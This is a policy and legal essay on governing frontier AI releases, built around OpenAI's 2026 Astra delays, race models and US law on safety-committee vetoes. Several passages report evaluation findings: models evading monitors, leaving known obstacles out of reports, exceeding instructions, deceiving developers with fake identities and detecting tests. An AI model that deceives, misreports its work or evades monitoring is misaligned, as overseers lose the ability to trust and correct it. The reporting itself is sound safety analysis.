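On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. But OpenAI considered its new safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

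OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organizations and then to paying customers. Only a small group of testers got access to its full hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

On September 28 OpenAI announced that it was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task.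 OpenAI still sold a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, seven weeks after that announcement. On most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and better at evading monitoring in some tests, according to the safety document summarized by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Those comparisons are with the September model, so they do not show how much OpenAI had improved on the model it withheld.

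### Who decided

| Date | Decision | Who explained it | Known role of the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Slow Astra's development and release | OpenAI, citing its tests and expert assessments | OpenAI informed it |
| September 3 | Release GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, citing its Preparedness Framework | Among the first testers of the full hacking abilities |
| September 28 | Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | The head of safety systems, after researchers raised concerns | None known |
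| November 17 | Release GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI, in its safety document | None known |

The government does not seem to have ordered the August delay. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

The Safety and Security Committee's role in the August and September decisions is unknown. OpenAI's statements about them do not mention a committee vote, and the Preparedness Framework leaves such decisions to leadership. The status of the staff who assess severe risks is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

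The September decision is therefore good evidence that safety staff can persuade management to give up a planned launch, but not that a committee can force management to do so. The circumstances were also unusual. OpenAI's models had recently broken into another company, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI executives were due at the White House the day after the announcement. A developer with no recent scandal might have gone ahead with the launch.

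### What the delays cost

Nobody has published an estimate of the sales OpenAI lost. The company wrote that its new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Pausing internal use also slows research when models do much of it. Fortune reported that in mid-August OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

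OpenAI's competitors did not wait. In mid-August Anthropic maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models in the week GPT-6 Astra came out. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic, according to Jackson.

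But the August delay does not seem to have hurt demand much. Eight days after GPT-6 Astra's launch, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because heavy use of the model was straining its computers, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). A company that cannot serve all its customers loses less by launching late. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). However, the delays were short, and the figures do not show what OpenAI would have earned without them.

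### When the date held: GPT-4o in 2024

Two years earlier, OpenAI had kept its launch date for GPT-4o and compressed the testing. It released the model on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that July that some safety staff had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risk, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that the tests took one week, which was enough time to finish them but not the best way to do it.

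The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had nine days and sometimes worked 20 hours a day, because executives wanted to launch before Google's event. Its sources said a further analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI told the Post that the launch had been stressful but that it had not cut corners. That August, OpenAI published a system card that rated the model's persuasion risk as borderline medium, a level at which its framework allowed release.

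Both newspapers relied largely on anonymous sources, but they agree that the launch date determined how long the testers had. A committee that received results on the last day could hardly have checked them. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI delayed its launches after seeing how much damage its own models could do.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this pressure mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*.

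A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the trailing team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *Δ*, for an expected payoff of almost *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The trailing team will therefore stay behind as long as *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses exactly that level, or 1 if *Δ*/*e* is above 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. That chance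 rises to 80% if enmity is 1, and falls to zero if enmity is 0.2.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), again up to a maximum of 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose 0.5 and three choose 0.33, so an extra competitor makes everyone less careful. Letting teams see each other's capabilities can also make the race more dangerous, because teams that know they are close are less careful. With two teams, the average lead is one third, so the winner's average safety falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

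The model leaves out a lot. It assumes a single race with one winner, while real developers release AI models every few months and share the market. It also assumes that safety only slows a team down, although customers may prefer a safer product. But it explains how a developer that wants to be careful can end up taking risks it would avoid if its rivals had to be careful too.

### Thirty days, alone or together

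Suppose Corvane has one competitor, Tessaly, also fictional. They split a market worth $20 million a day equally, and both plan to launch new models on March 2. Each new model will bring its maker an extra $2 million a day. Each day that only one company has released its new model, 0.2% of the market moves to that company and stays for a year. Corvane needs 30 days to repair its safeguards.

If Corvane waits alone, it loses $60 million in extra sales. It also loses 6% of the market, worth $1.2 million a day, or $438 million over the year. If both companies have to wait, each loses only the $60 million. The table compares each outcome with both companies launching on March 2.

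| | Corvane | Tessaly |
|---|---|---|
| Both launch on March 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Corvane waits | −$498 million | +$438 million |
| Only Tessaly waits | +$438 million | −$498 million |
| Both wait | −$60 million | −$60 million |

On sales alone, Corvane does better by launching, whether or not Tessaly does. If the flaw has a 5% chance of causing an accident that would cost Corvane $2 billion, the expected loss is $100 million. Waiting alone would cost $498 million, so it still does not make financial sense. Under a standstill, Corvane could make the repairs for $60 million, which is less than the expected loss. Waiting alone makes financial sense only if the chance of an accident is above about 25%, but under a standstill the threshold falls to 3%. Corvane's executives might therefore resist their own committee's hold and still support a law that made everyone wait.

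The result depends mostly on how many customers switch and how long they stay away, and the Astra delays provide no data on either. If nobody switched, Corvane would lose no more by waiting alone than by waiting together.

### A third company outside the law

In this version of the example, a third developer, Orrin, is in a country without a standstill. Corvane and Tessaly each have 40% of the market, and Orrin has 20%. Orrin launches on March 2 while the other two wait, and takes 0.1% of the market from each of them every day. After 30 days, Corvane and Tessaly have each lost 3% of the market, worth $219 million over a year, on top of the $60 million.

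The standstill now costs Corvane $279 million, still far less than $498 million but more than the $100 million it expects to save by avoiding an accident. Corvane would be better off without the standstill if Orrin took more than about half a percent of the market from it in total.

A law could reduce the leak by covering every model sold in the country, wherever its developer is based, just as merger waiting periods can cover foreign companies. Orrin would then have to wait before selling to American customers. It could still sell elsewhere, and if it published its weights, Americans could download them from abroad. A standstill is therefore most useful when the companies it doesn't cover are so far behind that their new models attract few customers.

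### Policies that depend on competitors

Both OpenAI and Anthropic allow for this problem in their rules. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

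Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of models it could not adequately control, but dropped the commitment in February 2026. It argued in its new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe", as quoted by Axios. Time reported that month that Anthropic would delay development if it both considered itself the leader in the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. A trailing company would have no duty to delay, and in a close race every company might believe it was behind.

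These clauses are reasonable for a company acting alone, since a developer that falls far behind can no longer influence the rest of the industry. But when several developers have them, one careless release can weaken everyone's safeguards. Executives can also cite them to oppose a committee that wants a delay. A committee whose power comes from a statute should be able to order a hold whatever competitors do, and leave it to the legislature to protect the company from unfair competition.

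### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The closest the federal government has come to a common waiting period is an executive order that President Trump issued on June 2, 2026. It directs national security agencies to set up a classified process for identifying the models it covers. Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before public release, and officials may share that access with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

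The order does not require developers to delay a release. Participation is voluntary and the 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gives officials three days breaks no rule. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* explains that the order contains no licensing requirement or government veto and leaves the release date to the developer. A company that waited the full 30 days while its competitor did not take part would therefore lose time to that competitor, unless it could use the wait for other launch preparations.

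The government review started slowly. In early August, officials briefed selected companies on a framework, but companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would conduct it, according to Axios. The government had not published the details by August 19. OpenAI had promised to let government agencies test Astra, and the federal government was among the first to get access to Astra's full hacking abilities, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. There seems to be no public list of the models officials have reviewed, and no public evidence that a review has changed a release date.

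The review may still have more influence than its text suggests, because after the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, a developer might reasonably treat an official's request for more time as an instruction.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to wait

In September Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui. On November 30 he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common safety thresholds in the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before building models beyond each threshold. The post describes OpenAI's own pause as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a company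 would pass the check.

A private agreement on release dates could break antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to keep new products off the market restricts what customers can buy. Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous construction. The Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful, because Congress had already chosen competition. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

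The legal risk depends on what the companies agree on. Sharing test methods or information about attacks is easier to defend because each company still chooses its own release date. A company may also announce a pause on its own, and others may respond, as long as they have not made a deal. But private conversations about who will pause, and for how long, could be used in court as evidence of a deal.

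A law that imposed the waiting period would mostly remove this problem, because the companies would be complying with the law rather than with an agreement among themselves. Congress could also exempt specific safety agreements from antitrust law and have a regulator check that the companies did not use them to fix prices or exclude smaller competitors.

### A wait for everyone or a veto for one

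A standstill also gives outsiders time to find what the developer missed. On September 28, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to Jackson. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use. The report came 25 days after the public release on September 3. If OpenAI had given the institute the final model that day and waited 30 days to release it, the findings could have arrived before the launch.

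The main objection to a standstill is that most of the waiting would be wasted. If Tessaly's model is safe, Tessaly loses $60 million so that Corvane can repair its own model. When Corvane waits alone, Tessaly gains the customers who switch, so the delay costs the two companies $60 million together. A standstill reduces Corvane's loss but doubles the combined loss to $120 million. It can also keep useful tools from people who need them, including security teams that could use a model like Astra to find and repair flaws, though early access for such teams would reduce that harm.

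Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, says pacing AI development should mean allowing "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay, Axios reports. Thirty days might be far too long for a small update and too short for a model with a new kind of dangerous ability. Companies would also lobby over the length. A company with a model nearly ready would want a short wait, and one that was behind might want a long one to catch up. A fixed end date can also make reviewers hurry, as the FDA's deadlines seem to have done.

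A committee veto avoids these problems because it stops only the model that worries the committee. But in the example a veto costs Corvane $498 million, and the executives will make sure the committee knows it. Members may save the veto for extreme cases, or ask only for delays that management would accept anyway.

Combining a legally required wait with a committee's own delay would reduce the penalty for delaying alone without holding every model for a month. Suppose the law required a 14-day wait for every new frontier model, and Corvane's committee then held its model for another 16 days. Tessaly would be ahead for 16 days instead of 30 and would take 3.2% of the market. Corvane's total loss would fall from $498 million to about $294 million. Tessaly would lose $28 million in sales during the first 14 days, but the customers it gained afterward would leave it about $206 million better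 off.

Companies would still race to finish training and start the 14-day period, since the first to file could launch first. The law should therefore start that period only when the committee has the complete test results. A company that rushed its tests, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o, would then gain nothing by submitting incomplete results.

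## Which powers courts would enforce

A committee's hold or veto has little force if a company can persuade a judge to set it aside. In the United States, corporate law determines whether a board can give up its power over releases and who can sue if the board takes that power back. Constitutional law limits what a legislature can impose on a company that objects.

### The board's power over the company

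OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages a company's business unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter is the founding document that a company files with the state, and changing it normally takes a vote of both the board and the stockholders. If the charter gives some of the board's powers to somebody else, that person also takes on the accompanying duties.

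Releasing a model is an ordinary business decision, so it belongs to the board, which usually leaves it to the executives. A published safety policy does not change who has this authority. The board can create a committee of directors and delegate its authority over releases to it. A refusal by that committee binds the executives for as long as the committee exists, so the strength of its veto depends largely on how easily somebody can abolish the committee.

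### The owner who abolished a committee

Conrad Black controlled Hollinger International, which owned the Chicago Sun-Times and London's Daily Telegraph. He had 72.8% of the votes through holding companies, although his economic stake was only about 15%. In *Hollinger International v. Black*, the judge, Strine (2004), described at length how Black used that control.

In 2003 an investor asked the board to look into more than $70 million in payments to Black and other executives. That November Black agreed to resign as chief executive, repay certain sums and lead a search for a deal that would benefit all the stockholders. Instead he secretly negotiated the sale of his own holding company, and with it control of the newspapers, to the Barclay brothers. The independent directors assigned a committee to respond. Black then used his votes to rewrite the bylaws, the company's internal rules. The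 new bylaws abolished the committee and required a unanimous board for significant decisions, so Black could block any of them.

Strine held that the corporation statute allowed the bylaws. Stockholders may regulate how a board works, and even eliminate a committee it created. But he struck the bylaws down because in Delaware "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". Black had broken his contract and his duty of loyalty, and the bylaws were the last step in that misconduct. Strine also blocked the sale to the Barclays. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his ruling on April 19, 2005, according to Delaware Litigation's *Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court in Hollinger Case* (2005).

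The ruling protects a committee against an owner or director who acts disloyally, but it does not make a committee permanent. The Delaware Supreme Court had upheld very restrictive bylaws in an earlier case, but Strine distinguished that case because the majority stockholder there had done nothing wrong and was only protecting its votes. He also left Black's holding company free to use its majority in any contested election of directors.

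Suppose Corvane's board had created its safety committee by resolution, and dissolved it on February 24 so that the March 2 launch could go ahead. If the directors sincerely thought the committee was exaggerating the danger, a court would probably treat the decision as a business judgment and let it stand. The committee would have a better case if the chief executive had hidden test results from the board or stood to receive a large bonus for launching on time.

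The court's speed would matter too. Strine held an expedited trial and ruled 40 days after Black notified the company of the Barclay deal, which is fast for such a complicated case. At that pace, a lawsuit filed on February 24 would end on April 5, so Corvane's committee would also need a temporary order before March 2.

### Can a board bind itself in advance?

In 2014, the investment bank Moelis & Company went public and signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required the board to get his approval for eighteen kinds of decision. He already held 96.8% of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). A pension fund that had bought shares in November 2014 sued in March 2023.

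In February 2024 the judge, J. Travis Laster, ruled that the approval rights violated section 141(a). The company had used a contract to take decisions away from its board, and only a statute or the charter can do that. Many other companies had similar agreements, so the ruling alarmed their lawyers. Delaware's legislature changed the law within months.

The amendment is section 122(18) of Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers*. It lets a company agree, in a contract with a current or prospective stockholder, to get the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies" before taking a specified action. The contract cannot contradict the charter or contain anything that Delaware law would forbid in a charter. If the company breaks the contract, the other party can seek the usual contract remedies.

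The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision on January 20, 2026, but did not decide whether the approval rights had violated section 141(a). According to *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026), the court ruled that the pension fund had waited too long to sue. Because the company could lawfully have put the same approval rights in its charter, the agreement was at worst "voidable", meaning it stood unless someone challenged it in time. The 2024 amendment did not cover lawsuits already under way.

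In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, Laster (2026) applied the new test that June and welcomed it, because the old rule could invalidate a whole chain of later company decisions. The test also helps safety committees, because a company that has followed a veto contract for years will find it hard to escape it by arguing that the contract was never valid.

The amendment covers only contracts with stockholders. OpenAI's nonprofit owns shares in the company, so its approval contract seems to be covered. A contract with an outside ethics board that owns no shares is not covered, and it would raise the question the Supreme Court left open. A company could perhaps solve this by selling the board a single share, although a court might ask whether the board had really signed as a stockholder.

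The founders of Goosehead, an insurance business, had approval rights much like those of Ken Moelis. The Goosehead settlement lets the board act without the founders' approval if it reasonably determines that its duties require this, normally after hearing from them. If Corvane's contract had such a clause, the directors could decide that a costly delay would breach their duty to stockholders, and launch the model. The contract would be stronger without the clause, especially if both sides agreed in advance that money could not make up for a breach and that a judge could order the company to comply.

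| Where the veto is written | Who can remove it | Would a Delaware court enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Executives or the board, at any time | Probably not |
| Board resolution creating a committee of directors | The board, or stockholders through the bylaws | Yes while it lasts, and a court may undo a disloyal abolition |
| Contract with a stockholder | The company and that stockholder | Yes, unless the charter or Delaware law conflicts with it |
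| Charter | The board and stockholders together | Yes |
| Statute | The legislature | Yes, if the legislature had the power to pass it |

### Could California impose a committee?

A California law requiring a safety committee at every large developer headquartered in the state would run into the internal affairs doctrine. Under that doctrine, only the state where a company is incorporated may regulate the relationships among the company and its officers, directors and shareholders.

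The leading Delaware case involved an investor that owned about 83% of the preferred shares of Examen, a Delaware company. A California statute would have given those shares a separate vote on Examen's merger, so the investor could have blocked it. By its terms, the statute applied to companies from other states if they did most of their business in California and people there held most of their voting shares. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply it. Holland (2005) wrote in *Vantagepoint Venture v. Examen, Inc* that the US Constitution requires the internal affairs rule in all but the rarest situations.

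The law firm WSGR reports that Delaware judges have since followed the same approach when a stockholder tried to use California's rules on inspecting company records. But a commentator on JD Supra doubted that California's courts would agree, so the result may depend on who sues first. Examen filed in Delaware five days before the investor filed in California, and the California court waited for the Delaware ruling.

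California's board diversity laws appeared to test the doctrine. SB 826 (2018) required public companies headquartered in the state to have at least one woman on the board, and more on larger boards. AB 979 (2020) required directors from listed racial, ethnic and LGBT groups, with fines of $100,000 for a first violation and $300,000 for later ones. Courts had blocked both laws by mid-2023, according to Cooley PubCo (2023).

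Judges blocked California's board diversity laws, SB 826 and AB 979, as discrimination, not as interference with internal affairs. A state judge found that SB 826 essentially set up a quota, according to Skadden's *California Trial Court Strikes Down Women on Boards Law* (2022). In *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. Weber* (2023), a federal judge in the Eastern District of California called AB 979 a racial quota. He had already dismissed the claim that it violated the internal affairs doctrine, and his final order does not explain why. A law requiring safety committees would not classify anyone by race or sex, so these rulings don't rule it out, but a dismissal without published reasons is weak support for it.

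California could lower the risk by regulating the release instead of the company. Holland noted that the doctrine does not cover the rights of people outside the company, such as those who sign contracts with it or are injured by it. A law could therefore forbid anyone to deploy a frontier model in California until a committee that met certain standards had approved it, and let the developer decide how to fit the committee into its structure. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small pens, even though most of the farms were in other states. That case concerned commerce and not corporate governance, but it suggests that a state can set conditions on what companies sell there.

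Congress can require listed companies to give a committee specific powers, wherever they are incorporated. In 2002 it required them to have independent audit committees with the power to hire and dismiss the auditor.

### Who could sue to enforce a veto

Like OpenAI's committee, most internal committees probably could not sue in their own name. Hollinger's independent directors avoided this problem because the board had given a special committee the power to sue on the company's behalf before the worst of the conflict, so Hollinger itself was the plaintiff. Corvane's charter or contract could give its safety committee the same power and money for its own lawyers. Otherwise, the committee would need permission from the executives it wants to stop before it could sue them.

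Stockholders can sue in several ways, but none is easy. A stockholder who is party to a contract granting a veto can sue for breach. Others can sue on the company's behalf, but usually only after asking the board to act or showing that asking would be pointless. At a public benefit corporation, the form that OpenAI and Anthropic use, holders of at least 2% of the shares can also sue directors for failing to balance profit against the company's mission. If the shares trade on an exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

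Section 124 of the same Delaware Code chapter provides a more direct route. Any stockholder can ask a court to stop a company from doing something it has no power to do, and Delaware's attorney general can sue to stop unauthorized business. If the company has already signed contracts, the court can set them aside and award the customers compensation for their losses, but not for the profits they expected. This remedy would fit Corvane's case, since it had promised customers access in early March.

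Section 124 might not cover a veto. A judge might say that Corvane has the power to release models and that the charter only decides who exercises it. A drafter could reduce the doubt by writing in the charter that the company has no power to release a frontier model without the committee's approval.

A stockholder also has to act quickly. The Moelis fund lost because it waited almost nine years to sue. Examen completed its merger on the day the Delaware Supreme Court refused to halt it, and a company can release an AI model even faster.

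Regulators can sue only if a statute or an agreement gives them something to enforce, as OpenAI's memorandum does for California's attorney general. Members of the public are the least likely to be able to sue. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury of her own, and in 2021 the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot remove this requirement just by creating a right to sue. Someone who fears a dangerous model but has not yet been harmed might not qualify. A committee chair might not either, because the harm would fall on other people. A federal law should therefore let the chair refer a breach to the Justice Department, which can always sue to enforce federal law.

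State courts can be more generous about who may sue. Skadden notes that the California judge in the SB 826 case let ordinary taxpayers challenge the law even though the state had never enforced it against a company. That rule helps people trying to stop illegal government spending, but it would not by itself help them stop a private company.

### When releasing a model is speech

The First Amendment restricts the government, so it does not prevent a company from restricting its own speech. Courts can also enforce a promise to stay silent. In 1991 the Supreme Court allowed a man to recover damages from newspapers that had promised to keep his name secret and then printed it. A veto that Corvane accepted by contract or wrote into its charter is therefore fairly safe from a free speech challenge. The free speech problem arises when a law forces a company to obey a committee it does not want.

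The closest cases concern encryption software. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon, and Daniel Bernstein needed an export license to post his encryption program online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 in his favor. It held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech, and that the license rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm final deadline and allowed no review by a court. The full court then withdrew the panel's ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. The ruling is therefore not a binding precedent.

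Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs for his students, won a more lasting but narrower ruling in 2000. Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may regulate what code makes computers do if it has a substantial interest and burdens speech no more than it needs to. In 2001 a third court used similar reasoning to uphold an order barring a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs.

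These cases don't clearly cover model weights. Nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation, and the Bernstein panel limited its ruling to source code. But researchers study published weights and learn from them. A court would probably give publishing weights some protection and then apply the Junger test, since the danger comes from what the model can do. The government would be less likely to win if it tried to stop a research paper.

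Selling access through an interface looks more like providing a service, but the customer receives mostly words. In May 2025, in a case about a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida said she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The family agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's view. In August 2025 a federal judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive AI-generated election content, in a case where people had used AI tools to make their own political point.

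These rulings suggest that courts protect people who speak with the help of AI more readily than they protect the AI's output. No appeals court seems to have settled the question, and neither ruling concerned a rule about releasing a model. If a court decided that a release was not speech, a legislature would need only a rational reason to impose a veto.

Forcing a company to explain itself also raises a free speech problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made online businesses write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and on how they would reduce the risk. The court thought the state was making companies give opinions on a controversial subject and act as its censors. The reports were mostly confidential, but that did not change the outcome. Courts are much more willing to let the government require companies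 to disclose plain facts about a product. An AI law is therefore more likely to be upheld if it requires companies to disclose test results, the committee's vote and a list of safeguards than if it requires them to judge whether a model is good for society.

### Why a short hold is safer than an open veto

In 1962 Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film. Freedman challenged the requirement itself, and in 1965 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed his conviction. Maryland had left it to the exhibitor to challenge a refusal in court. In one earlier case, the first ruling took four months and the final ruling six.

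The Court did not forbid every system of review before publication. It required three safeguards:

- The censor, not the speaker, must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the material.
- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and must only preserve the existing situation.
- The court must decide promptly.

The Supreme Court set specific deadlines under these rules in a 1971 case about photographs that customs officers had seized. It read the law as giving the government 14 days to start a case and the court 60 days to finish it.

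An open-ended veto lacks all three of Freedman's safeguards. If Corvane's committee refused its approval and the law provided no further step, Corvane would have to sue, prove its case and wait for a ruling. Hamburger made a similar objection to research ethics boards, but courts have barely considered it.

A brief hold can meet the safeguards if someone other than the company has to go to court to extend it. Suppose Corvane's committee orders a hold on February 22, and the law copies the customs deadlines. A regulator would have to go to court by March 8, or Corvane could launch. If the regulator filed, the judge would have to rule by May 7. The engineers expect to finish the repairs on March 30, so the case would probably end before the May 7 deadline. Provisional orders under the FRONTIER Act can last 45 days without a judge hearing a dispute about the evidence, so a developer that published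 weights would have a serious argument against them.

The government might answer that Freedman does not apply. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could require permits for large events in its parks without these safeguards, because the permit rules did not depend on what people would say. A rule about whether a model can break into a computer network looks similar, since it concerns an ability rather than an opinion. A rule against models that explain how to make a pathogen is harder to describe that way. The legislature would be wise to include the safeguards in either case, since they would place little burden on a careful regulator.

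Even with the safeguards, the government would have to justify the restraint. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, because he thought a mistake could lead to nuclear war. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information. This is the best precedent for stopping a release that might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. But it is one trial judge's temporary order, and the case also shows how little a restraint achieves once the information is available elsewhere.

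### Public power in private hands

A developer could also argue, based on *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), that the government had handed its power to private people. Congress had let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal set maximum hours for the whole industry if representatives of more than half its miners agreed. The Supreme Court struck this down, objecting that private persons could control competitors whose interests were opposed to their own.

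Four years later, the Court upheld a revised coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a government commission approved, changed or rejected them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court applied the same distinction to a private company that runs the fund subsidizing phone and internet service in rural and poor areas. The company calculates the figures behind the fee that phone companies must pay into the fund. The justices upheld the arrangement by six votes to three because the Federal Communications Commission keeps the final decision. The figures take effect after 14 days even if the commission does nothing, so apparently an agency does not have to review every decision, as long as it has the power to.

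Whether review comes before or after a decision takes effect can matter. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the firm would be out of business by the time it won. A developer could make the same argument about a veto that lasted until its model was obsolete.

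A committee that binds only its own company is in a much stronger legal position than the coal producers were. Corvane's committee would restrict only Corvane, which would have chosen its members. Federal law already relies on such bodies, including research ethics boards, drug makers' quality units and the audit committees of listed companies. But the Supreme Court does not seem to have decided whether Congress can give an internal committee a veto, so this conclusion rests on these comparisons.

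The risk grows as the committee becomes more separate from the company. An industry-wide committee with members from Tessaly, Corvane's rival, would resemble the arrangement in Carter Coal. In 1928 the Supreme Court also struck down a Seattle rule that required a charity to get its neighbors' consent before building a larger home for the elderly poor. The neighbors could refuse out of selfishness or caprice, and nobody could review their decision. Conflict-of-interest rules, a written standard for refusing a release and a quick appeal to an agency would answer most of this objection.

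### How each power would fare

Each row of the table covers a power that a law imposes on an unwilling company, except the row on a veto that the company accepts. "Precedent" means that a statute or decided case covers the main point, and "inference" means that the result depends on comparison with cases about something else.

| Power | Strongest challenge | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
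| Advisory review | A state is regulating the internal affairs of a Delaware company | Stands if the law makes review a condition of deploying a model in the state; uncertain if it dictates the company's structure | Precedent for the doctrine, inference for the exception |
| Comply or explain | The law compels a company to publish opinions | Stands if it asks for facts about tests and safeguards; at risk if it asks for views on social harm | Precedent on compelled reports, inference for AI |
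| Override notice | The law compels a report to the government | Probably stands, because the notice can be factual | Inference |
| Suspensory hold | Prior restraint, if the release is speech | Probably stands if it is short and the government must then go to court | Precedent for the safeguards, inference that they apply to models |
| Binding veto that the company accepts | The board cannot give its power away | Stands in a charter or a contract with a stockholder | Precedent |
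| Binding veto imposed by law | Prior restraint, and public power in private hands | At risk for published weights; better chances for paid access, if the company can appeal quickly to an agency or court | Inference |
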